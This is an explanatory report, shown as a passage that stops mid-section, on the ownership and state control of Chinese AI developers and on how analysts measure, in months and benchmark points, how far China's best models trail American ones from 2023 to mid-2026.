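# How far China lags the United States in AI, and what state control does to innovation and misuse

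## Who builds AI in China, and what does the state control?

China has the second most capable artificial intelligence (AI) industry in the world, after the United States. Its best models are months behind the best American ones, though researchers and governments disagree about how many. The Chinese Communist Party, which governs China as a one-party state, has treated AI as a national goal since 2017 and can intervene in almost any business, including the companies that build these models.

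The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a frontier model of two years ago would not count as one today. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. For example, a benchmark might consist of a few hundred programming problems, with the score being the share a model solves.

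Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Compute is expensive. The Beijing developer Z.ai spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, including 1.15 billion on computing fees, according to Caixin Global (2026).

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that many Chinese firms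 publish open weights, while most of the top American models are closed. Publishing weights affects control as well as business, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copies of it.

### The developers and their owners

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the Chinese developer best known abroad, mainly for R1, a model it released in January 2025. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 and funded it from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he runs. He took no outside money until June 2026, when DeepSeek raised $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Under the deal's unusual terms, commercial investors such as the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, which gave them no votes and locked up their money for five years. Only the state's AI investment fund bought in directly and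 kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder.

Filings suggest that state money plays a smaller part in DeepSeek than Lazarus (2026) gives it in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), an ownership study from a firm that sells this kind of data, put the state fund's stake at 0.28 percent in August 2026 and Liang's own economic interest at 81.6 percent. A stake that small cannot outvote Liang, so any influence it carries must come from who holds it. State investment grew in a second round, which valued the company at about $92 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* lists two state-owned phone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, among the investors in a vehicle that now holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek. China Mobile contributed about 7.7 percent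 of the round, equivalent to a little over 1 percent of the company.

Moonshot, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. Yang Zhilin, who had worked at Google and Meta, founded it in 2023 with two others, and the e-commerce company Alibaba led a $1 billion round in February 2024, according to The Next Web (2026). No government body directly owns shares in Moonshot's Beijing company. WireScreen traced each fund and partnership on the share register back to its own investors and found that eighteen government bodies indirectly hold a total of 18.1 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for Yang. The largest holder among them is the national social security fund, with 7.4 percent. A pension fund's investment in a fast-growing start-up is fairly weak evidence that anyone in government directs the company, so the total probably overstates the state's control. The total also covers only the Chinese operating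 company. Moonshot's foreign investors invested through a holding company abroad, which files nothing in China.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department in 2019 and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its prospectus shows that eight allied shareholders held 30.2 percent, government bodies 4.9 percent, and Tsinghua, a public university, 3.5 percent. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that Beijing's state-owned capital was among the cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a listing opens. Z.ai needed the money because it lost about twelve yuan for every yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025. It had wanted to list in Shanghai but turned to Hong Kong when the mainland securities regulator gave it no answer.

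Alibaba is a much older and larger company, with shareholders around the world. It develops the Qwen models, many of them open-weight, and rents out computing to other businesses. Chan puts its planned AI spending at more than $53 billion over three years. That is a lot by Chinese standards, but the four biggest American data-centre builders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Alibaba also finances its competitors, holding shares in three of the five leading Chinese start-ups. Tencent, which also has its own frontier models, has invested in all five (the other two are MiniMax and StepFun, both in Shanghai).

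Unlike the other four companies, Huawei, a telecoms equipment maker, matters more as a supplier of AI chips than as a developer of models, now that US export controls keep the best American chips out of China. Chinese-made chips took 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, and Huawei accounted for roughly half of those sales. Although Huawei describes itself as a private company owned entirely by 169,054 current and retired employees, with its founder Ren Zhengfei holding about 0.59 percent, it also coordinates the network of Chinese chip factories and toolmakers that Beijing hopes will make the country self-sufficient. Of the five companies, it is probably the closest to a national programme.

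Most of these developers are private firms, and none of the leading start-ups began as a state company. The wider industry is similar. Since 2023, companies have had to file public-facing generative AI models with regulators before launch. *China's AI Landscape*, by Zilan Qian, examines more than 6,000 of these filings, up to November 2025, and finds that private companies dominated both the development and the deployment of models throughout. State bodies also filed, though mostly for narrower purposes such as hospital assistants, bank chatbots and a model for civil engineers. The registry omits military work and anything a company uses only internally, and it lists each family of models once, however many versions follow.

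### How the party-state reaches private firms

China's Communist Party sits above the government and sets its policy, and writers on China call the two together the party-state. Its most visible policy tool is the national plan. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a global leader in AI by 2030. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, say the plan mobilised existing funds and institutions. It steered government venture funds towards AI without creating new funding mechanisms, and it gave ministries, provinces and companies a reason to start their own projects. They call AI Plus, a later programme to spread AI through the ordinary economy, "more like a policy meme" than a plan with assigned duties.

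Three central agencies matter most. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the 2017 plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, became the dominant agency after 2020 because the party worried that recommendation algorithms and deepfakes would weaken its control of information. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, gained influence after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Chinese leaders saw that their industry had fallen behind. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which Beijing loosens control when it feels technologically weak and tightens it when it feels strong. Companies also have some influence. In 2023, scholars and firms objected to the CAC's draft rules for generative AI, and the final version was milder.

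Provinces and cities do much of the spending. They compete to meet central goals because local officials want investment and want to look competent to their superiors. Qian found that Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its top reward for AI models from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and that Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for large foundation models. Other cities hand out vouchers for compute. Five provinces account for over 80 percent of the models in the registry. Some of those models probably exist because of the rewards, as Qian warns, so their number is a poor measure of innovation.

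The party also has a presence inside companies. Its constitution calls for a branch in any enterprise with three or more party members, as *From Party Policy to Law* (2026) notes. Von Carnap (2025), in *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*, cites official figures of 1.6 million such party cells in private companies by 2023; Alibaba alone had 200 in 2018. The figures don't show what the cells do, which ranges from political instruction for staff to, in some firms, pressure on executive decisions. A rarer device is the golden share, a tiny stake that carries special rights, such as naming a director or vetoing certain decisions. State entities hold golden shares in units of Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Von Carnap thinks their main purpose is control over content and data, which falls well short of deciding how a laboratory trains its next model.

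The state can also control companies without owning shares in them. In 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech. The authorities stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's finance affiliate, at the last minute, Ma disappeared from public view for three months, and Alibaba later paid a $2.8 billion fine for monopolistic practices. Regulators also summon firms to formal interviews about their conduct. They did so 11,159 times in 2024, up from 8,608 in 2022, though these figures cover far more than AI companies. DeepSeek's success drew similar attention. Officials in its home province reportedly screen potential investors and have told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees have handed in their passports. According to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, Moonshot had to unwind its overseas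 holding company before it could apply to list in Hong Kong, after new action by Chinese regulators.

### What "top-down" means here

In a top-down state system, the government sets technological goals centrally and can direct or stop firms with little check from courts, press or voters. China plainly sets such goals, and the Ant and DeepSeek cases leave little doubt that it can stop firms. It also directs firms in the chip industry, where Chan compares the drive for self-sufficiency to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. *China's AI Policies* supports the label more broadly, describing AI as part of a decades-old industrial policy under which the state directs investment in infrastructure and research.

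The label is much less accurate for model development. Liang Wenfeng used a hedge fund's profits to start a laboratory without orders from any ministry. *China scaling AI like platform company* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) likens the government to the operator of an online marketplace, which sets the rules and lets the sellers compete. An earlier essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta called the idea of a monolithic, top-down Chinese AI programme a myth, noting that provincial and local governments carried out the 2017 plan.

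This may be changing. Adam Bartley argues that the party now treats AI as a matter of national security and is asserting vertical control over it, putting pressure on local governments and private firms to comply. The passports, Moonshot's restructuring and changes in funding support his argument. Washington has barred American investors from Chinese AI companies since January 2025, and Lazarus reports that Beijing is now shutting them out too, which leaves more room for state funds. The picture of a decentralised, privately led industry is well supported up to 2025 but less certain for late 2026.

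### Private misuse and state misuse

Private misuse is harmful use of AI by criminals, firms or others outside government, such as a swindler who clones a voice to empty someone's bank account. State misuse is harmful use by a government, against its own people or abroad, such as police using face recognition to track down peaceful critics. Treating the two as one hides a trade-off, because the same measure can make private misuse harder and state misuse easier.

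China's planned digital identity system, for example, will give companies less access to users' personal information and the government more, according to Singer and Sheehan. That would leave dishonest firms with less data to abuse but security agencies with more. Real-name registration for deepfake services similarly exposes both fraudsters and satirists. Central control could also increase the risk of state abuse without reducing criminal misuse, if criminals download open-weight models and run them out of regulators' sight while the police keep their new data.

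### Two disputes

Most arguments about Chinese AI are about two questions. The first is how far China's best models trail America's, how to measure the gap, and what causes it. Chan put the gap at "several months or more" in April 2026 and blamed a shortage of compute, which he traced to export controls and limited capital. The second is whether direction from the top speeds or slows AI development, and whether it makes harmful uses more or less likely. The cause of the lag matters to this second question because a lag caused by American chip controls is poor evidence about party rule, while one caused by censorship, or by founders' fear of ending up like Jack Ma, would be strong evidence against it.

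## How is a lag measured in months?

Most published figures for China's lag are backward-looking, meaning they measure the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. For example, if a Chinese model released in April 2026 performs about as well as an American model released in August 2025, the lag is eight months. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that people usually mean the backward-looking figure. The forward-looking figure is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much today's AI speeds up work on the next generation.

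A lag in months can mean how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, or how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower advances as fast as the leader did. A country whose progress stalled tomorrow could be six months behind by the first measure and many years behind by the second.

To work out either figure, an analyst needs a common scale for all the models and a rule for matching scores to dates. Both choices can change the answer by months.

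### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark is a poor way to measure the lag. Its scores don't separate the best models once they all score near 100 percent, or when the test is so hard that they all score near zero. Two models also often don't have scores on the same benchmarks.

Testers get around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. It estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, using only a record of which questions each student answered correctly. A student who scores 60 percent on a hard exam can then be rated above one who scores 80 percent on an easy exam.

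The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, treats models as the students. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a simple version of the theory, in which the chance that a model solves a task is

σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. The chance is 73 percent when capability is one unit above difficulty, and 95 percent when it is three units above. A computer searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning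 and mathematics) so that a domain with many tests would not dominate the others.

CAISI then converts θ into points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260. The 460-point difference is 2.3 triplings, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3 to the power 2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves the task 12.5 times out of 13.5, or about 93 percent of the time.

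The tripling is probably a rounded figure. A later chart in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) equates 400 points with ten times the odds, as chess ratings do. At that rate, 460 points multiply the odds by 14 instead of 12.5, but the answer is still about 93 percent.

CAISI's formula assumes that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, drops that assumption. It works with a model's score on a whole benchmark and gives each benchmark its own slope, α (alpha):

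expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope reflects how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from a score of 20 percent to 80 percent. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. A model that improves from 145 to 150 therefore gains 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks are very good at ranking models whose ECI is close to the benchmark's difficulty, but nearly useless for ranking other models.

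The numbers on the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to them. An ECI point is much bigger than a CAISI point. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are about 9 points apart on the ECI and 460 apart on CAISI's scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that scores shift when new results arrive, because Epoch refits all the models together. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECI of 156.6 in Epoch's May 2026 analysis and 154.6 in its September analysis. Two points is nearly two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, so refitting alone can noticeably change a measured lag.

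A more basic weakness is that a single number can't really capture what a model can do, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, concedes. The paper uses one for simplicity and checks where it fails. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Any lag computed from the index is an average over skills like these, so a country whose developers concentrate on programming will be closer to the frontier in programming than its overall lag suggests, and further behind in some other skill.

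### Steps or trend lines

Developers release models every few weeks or months, so the frontier advances in jumps. One way to handle this is to treat the leader's level on any date as its best score so far, which rises in a step each time a better model comes out. The follower's score almost always falls between two steps. Counting from the release of the leader's lower-scoring model makes the lag too long, and counting from the higher-scoring one makes it too short.

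For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one ECI point as equal. It then averages the lag over all the days. The one-point allowance can change the result a lot. DeepSeek V4 Pro has an ECI of 149.2. GPT-5 passed that level on 7 August 2025, so without the allowance the lag at DeepSeek's release was 8.5 months, close to CAISI's estimate of about 8. With the allowance, GPT-5's score of 150.0 counts as a tie, so the lag is measured from GPT-5 Pro in October and drops to 6.5 months.

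A stepped record also makes the lag depend on the day of measurement, because the lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. On 15 July 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. OpenAI had passed that level on 11 December 2025, so China was 7.1 months behind. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. That drop reflects the timing of the release rather than one day's engineering progress. Measuring the lag on launch day therefore makes the follower look closer than it usually is, and most commentary appears in launch week.

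The alternative is to fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines, in units of time. CAISI fits its lines by least squares, the standard method, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. scaling01 prefers this approach because it treats leader and follower alike, depends less on the timing of one release, and shows whether the gap is growing. The result depends on the shape of the curve, however, and trend lines hide sudden changes. If a Chinese developer has sped up, a line fitted mostly to its older models will overstate the lag until several more releases reflect the change.

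Such a break came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first came out in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by about 6 points a year for ordinary language models and 14 points a year for reasoning models. A single straight line through both periods would give the wrong date for almost every score.

### One model, several lags

Different methods can give very different lags for the same model, as they did for Kimi K3. scaling01 made all of the estimates below within days of the model's announcement on 16 July 2026.

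| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's or Z.ai's own trend | 8.6 to 8.8 |
| Forward to Mythos Preview, on China's overall trend | 11 |

The first row can be reconstructed from the models' rankings and ages. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into an index from 0 to 100, ranked Kimi K3 third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was 37 days (1.2 months) old, and Opus 4.8 was 49 days (1.6 months) old.

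For the ECI, scaling01 had to estimate Kimi K3's score because Epoch had not yet published one. Converting the model's result on the Artificial Analysis index gave 158.3. Scaling01 instead used an estimate from individual benchmark results, which was 155.5 with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex, released 161 days (5.3 months) earlier, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 133 days (4.4 months) earlier. By September Epoch had published its own score of 157.3, almost two points higher, which still fell between the same two models. The estimated lag therefore stayed the same, partly because the gap between those models' scores is wide enough to absorb an error of that size.

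One lag is about three times the other mostly because the two indexes test different things. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count, and programming is among Kimi K3's strengths. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a 13-point gain over Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6. The preliminary ECI also drew on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics on which Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. scaling01 regards the Artificial Analysis index as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems right. Someone choosing a programming assistant might care most about the first row of the table. The ECI rows are better evidence of how far China's best general-purpose model trails America's.

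The measured lag also depends on whether the benchmarks are public. *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

On both indexes, the trend lines give a longer lag than the nearest models do. This is probably because Kimi K3 scored above the Chinese trend, and using a trend line means treating some of that excess as luck. If the next few Chinese models also score above that trend, the shorter estimates will have been more accurate.

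The forward-looking rows measure the lag behind Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161 by converting a score from Anthropic's own version of the index. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year. If that trend continued, Moonshot would reach 161 on 23 December 2026, and Z.ai would reach it eight days later on its own trend. scaling01 counts Moonshot's 8.6-month lag from the launch of Mythos Preview. When Kimi K3 appeared, 3.3 of those months had passed, so Moonshot still needed about 5.3 months. A forward-looking lag counted from the leader's launch is a prediction of what the backward-looking lag will be when the follower reaches the leader's score.

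The forecasts are also very uncertain. On the trend for China as a whole, the 90 percent band runs from 8.7 to 14.4 months, and that leaves out the uncertainty in Mythos Preview's estimated score. All the forecasts assume that past trends continue. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object that such forecasts cannot tell American companies whether they could slow down without losing their lead. Some of China's capability comes from American models, for instance through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too, and extrapolating the two trends separately would miss that.

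In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed, without using a formula, that the model was at least four months behind and most likely six, which is close to the ECI estimates. The post adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that each month of lag contains more progress than it used to.

### Why points and percentages are not months

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. To convert either figure to months, we would need to know how long the leader took to cover that last part of the scale.

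Percentage gaps also depend on how hard the tests are. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71 on CAISI's hacking challenges. Under the formula, a gap of 460 CAISI points means a difference of 43 percentage points on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, but only 9 on a task that it solves 90 percent of the time, because GPT-5.5 can't score above 100. As models improve and the tests in an index become easy for them, the percentage gap will shrink even if the follower isn't catching up. This could explain some of the fall from 9 percent to 3.

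Scores on an open-ended scale such as the ECI aren't compressed at the top, but converting a gap in points to months still requires a rate of progress. A 7-point gap is six months at 14 points a year, but it would be fourteen months at 6 points a year, the rate for older models.

One of Epoch's best-known figures therefore looks too low. Epoch AI reported that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months. But at 14 points a year, 8 points is 6.9 months. Epoch also compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months apart.

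The explanation is in how Epoch defines catching up. It gets the 8 points by averaging the daily difference between the two scores. To get the lag in months, it takes the best open-weight model on a given day and finds the most recent date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better. To test that, Epoch repeatedly resamples its benchmark results at random, refits the index and compares the two models. If the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the refits, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even if it loses in all the others. This matches open-weight models to later, stronger rivals and shortens the lag.

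Epoch also tried the stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's central score to be higher than its rival's, and the average lag rose to six months. So the generous treatment of ties accounts for about two of the three missing months. The third probably comes from rounding and from the conversion, since 14 points a year is an average over almost two years and the real record moves in uneven jumps.

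Six months is the better single estimate. The 5 percent rule is a reasonable test of when the data stopped showing a clear difference, but it favors models with few results. A model's score varies more between refits when Epoch has fewer results for it, which makes it easier for the model to tie with a stronger one. It can therefore look closer to the frontier than an equally good model with more results.

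An earlier estimate from Epoch AI has a similar mismatch, reporting a 7-point gap as three months. Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models, which treats models as tied only if they are within one point, finds an average lag of seven months since 2023, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The periods and sets of models differ, but some of the difference between Epoch's four-month and seven-month estimates comes from using different rules for ties.

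## How far behind have Chinese models been since 2023?

Every model that has set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from an American developer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, said in China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since. Epoch's record supports neither figure, unless Zhang meant the first to describe the years before 2023.

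### R1 and the rest of 2025

DeepSeek came unusually close to the frontier with R1 in January 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, R1 trailed the top American model by only 5 rating points the next month on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, placed R1 a little further behind. In June 2025 it published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, each of which had made eight attempts at 131 tasks. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. R1's time horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, and 29 minutes for the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. R1 was therefore three to four months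 behind.

The gap then widened to between six and seven months. DeepSeek's May 2025 update, R1-0528, could handle tasks of 31 minutes, a level American models had passed between October and December 2024. By the time of the update, OpenAI's o3 could handle tasks of 92 minutes. According to METR, DeepSeek's mid-2025 models matched the frontier of late 2024.

These figures are rough. METR's uncertainty range for R1-0528 ran from 13 to 64 minutes, wide enough to cover nearly every leading American model from mid-2024 to early 2025. METR also spent only about a working day getting the best out of each model, less than on some other models, so it may have underrated the Chinese ones. If a model has to succeed 80 percent of the time, R1-0528's time horizon drops below four minutes and the lag grows to between eight and eleven months.

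Epoch's scores for the second half of 2025 show Chinese progress stalling, though this may partly reflect sparse data. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released four leading models between July and December, and all four scored between 144.6 and 145.3. None had reached o3, which scored 146.8 and had been out since April, so on 1 December the lag was seven and a half months. When Epoch later refitted the index, DeepSeek's V3.2 gained almost two points and came within one point of o3. Epoch counts that as a tie, which would make GPT-5, released in August, the first clearly better American model and cut the lag to just under four months.

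In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and reported test scores but no lag in months. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost all of the benchmarks. The gaps were widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally* (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis had placed it second in the world, just behind GPT-5. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two assessments may have differed because the model was stronger in some subjects than in others. It scored 84 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was then five and a half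 months old. But it trailed Opus 4 by 56 to 67 on a programming benchmark and by 51 to 67 on one of the hacking benchmarks. Its lag was therefore shorter than five and a half months in mathematics and longer in programming and hacking.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026

CAISI first estimated the lag in months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested so far. In results published on 1 May 2026, it estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. The table compares DeepSeek's scores with those of OpenAI's newest model and of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old.

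| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
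| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

There was almost no gap in mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three tests and tied with GPT-5.5 on one. But the tests use high-school competition problems, and every model in the table solved more than 90 percent of them, so the tests don't distinguish well between the models.

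But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored far below GPT-5.5 on the two held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. DeepSeek passed 44 percent of the checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78 percent. ARC-AGI-2, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a set of questions that only a few outside parties may have seen. DeepSeek scored 46 and GPT-5.5 scored 79. The gap was larger on the hacking test, at 39 points, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the challenges.

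DeepSeek's technical report found V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, which would make the lag only about two months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, confirming that it had set the model up properly, so the six-month difference between the two estimates comes mostly from the choice of tests. CAISI's estimate is the better guide to general ability because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, while DeepSeek chose what to publish.

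The cost comparison favoured DeepSeek. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model CAISI found that did about as well on public benchmarks without costing significantly more per unit of text. On problems that both models solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. Buyers who needed no more than that level of ability therefore had a good reason to choose the Chinese model, despite the lag.

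### Can an American agency judge a Chinese rival?

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and critics doubt that it can be neutral. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) cites a popular thread on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, that called the agency's DeepSeek evaluation a "hit piece". The thread may date from the 2025 evaluation, for which there was more evidence to support the charge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced those results with the words "American AI dominates", and CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan that refers to "adversary" AI. The same agency designed PortBench, a private test that outsiders can't check.

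CAISI weights its five domains equally, but among the nine tests in the table, mathematics has three while hacking and abstract reasoning have one each. The single hacking test therefore counts for as much as all three mathematics tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weakest in the domains with only one test. A security agency has reasons to care about hacking, but a different weighting could support a shorter estimate of the lag.

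Even so, the eight-month figure is fairly well supported. ARC-AGI-2, which isn't a government test, shows nearly the same gap as PortBench. Epoch's scores, which are independent of CAISI, also match V4 Pro with GPT-5 and give a similar lag unless near-ties count. CAISI's findings on cost are further evidence against simple bias. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, and seven months later it reported the reverse.

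Eight months was also close to what most people in Washington already believed. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a hearing that spring that observers generally put China about seven months behind, according to AEI.

### Stanford's 2.7 percent

Stanford HAI concluded nearly the opposite at about the same time, writing that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". As of March 2026, the best American model led by 2.7 percent.

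That percentage comes from Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the top Chinese model, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of 1,464. But Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point, so only the differences between them are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent without changing anything about the models. The gap is more meaningful as a win rate. On the usual chess scale, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

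Stanford is right that the two models were hard to tell apart on ordinary questions. That doesn't show they were equally good at a day's programming, which few Arena voters can judge from two answers on a screen. Stanford HAI also cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can improve their ranking by privately testing several versions of a model and by training on Arena-style data. All four leading American companies were still ahead of the best Chinese model.

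### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

The measured lag shrank over the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai claimed, for programming only, that the model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both at most two months old. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so Z.ai's improvements did not carry over to that test.

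Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the release had "reset the AI race overnight". Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that Chinese models lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

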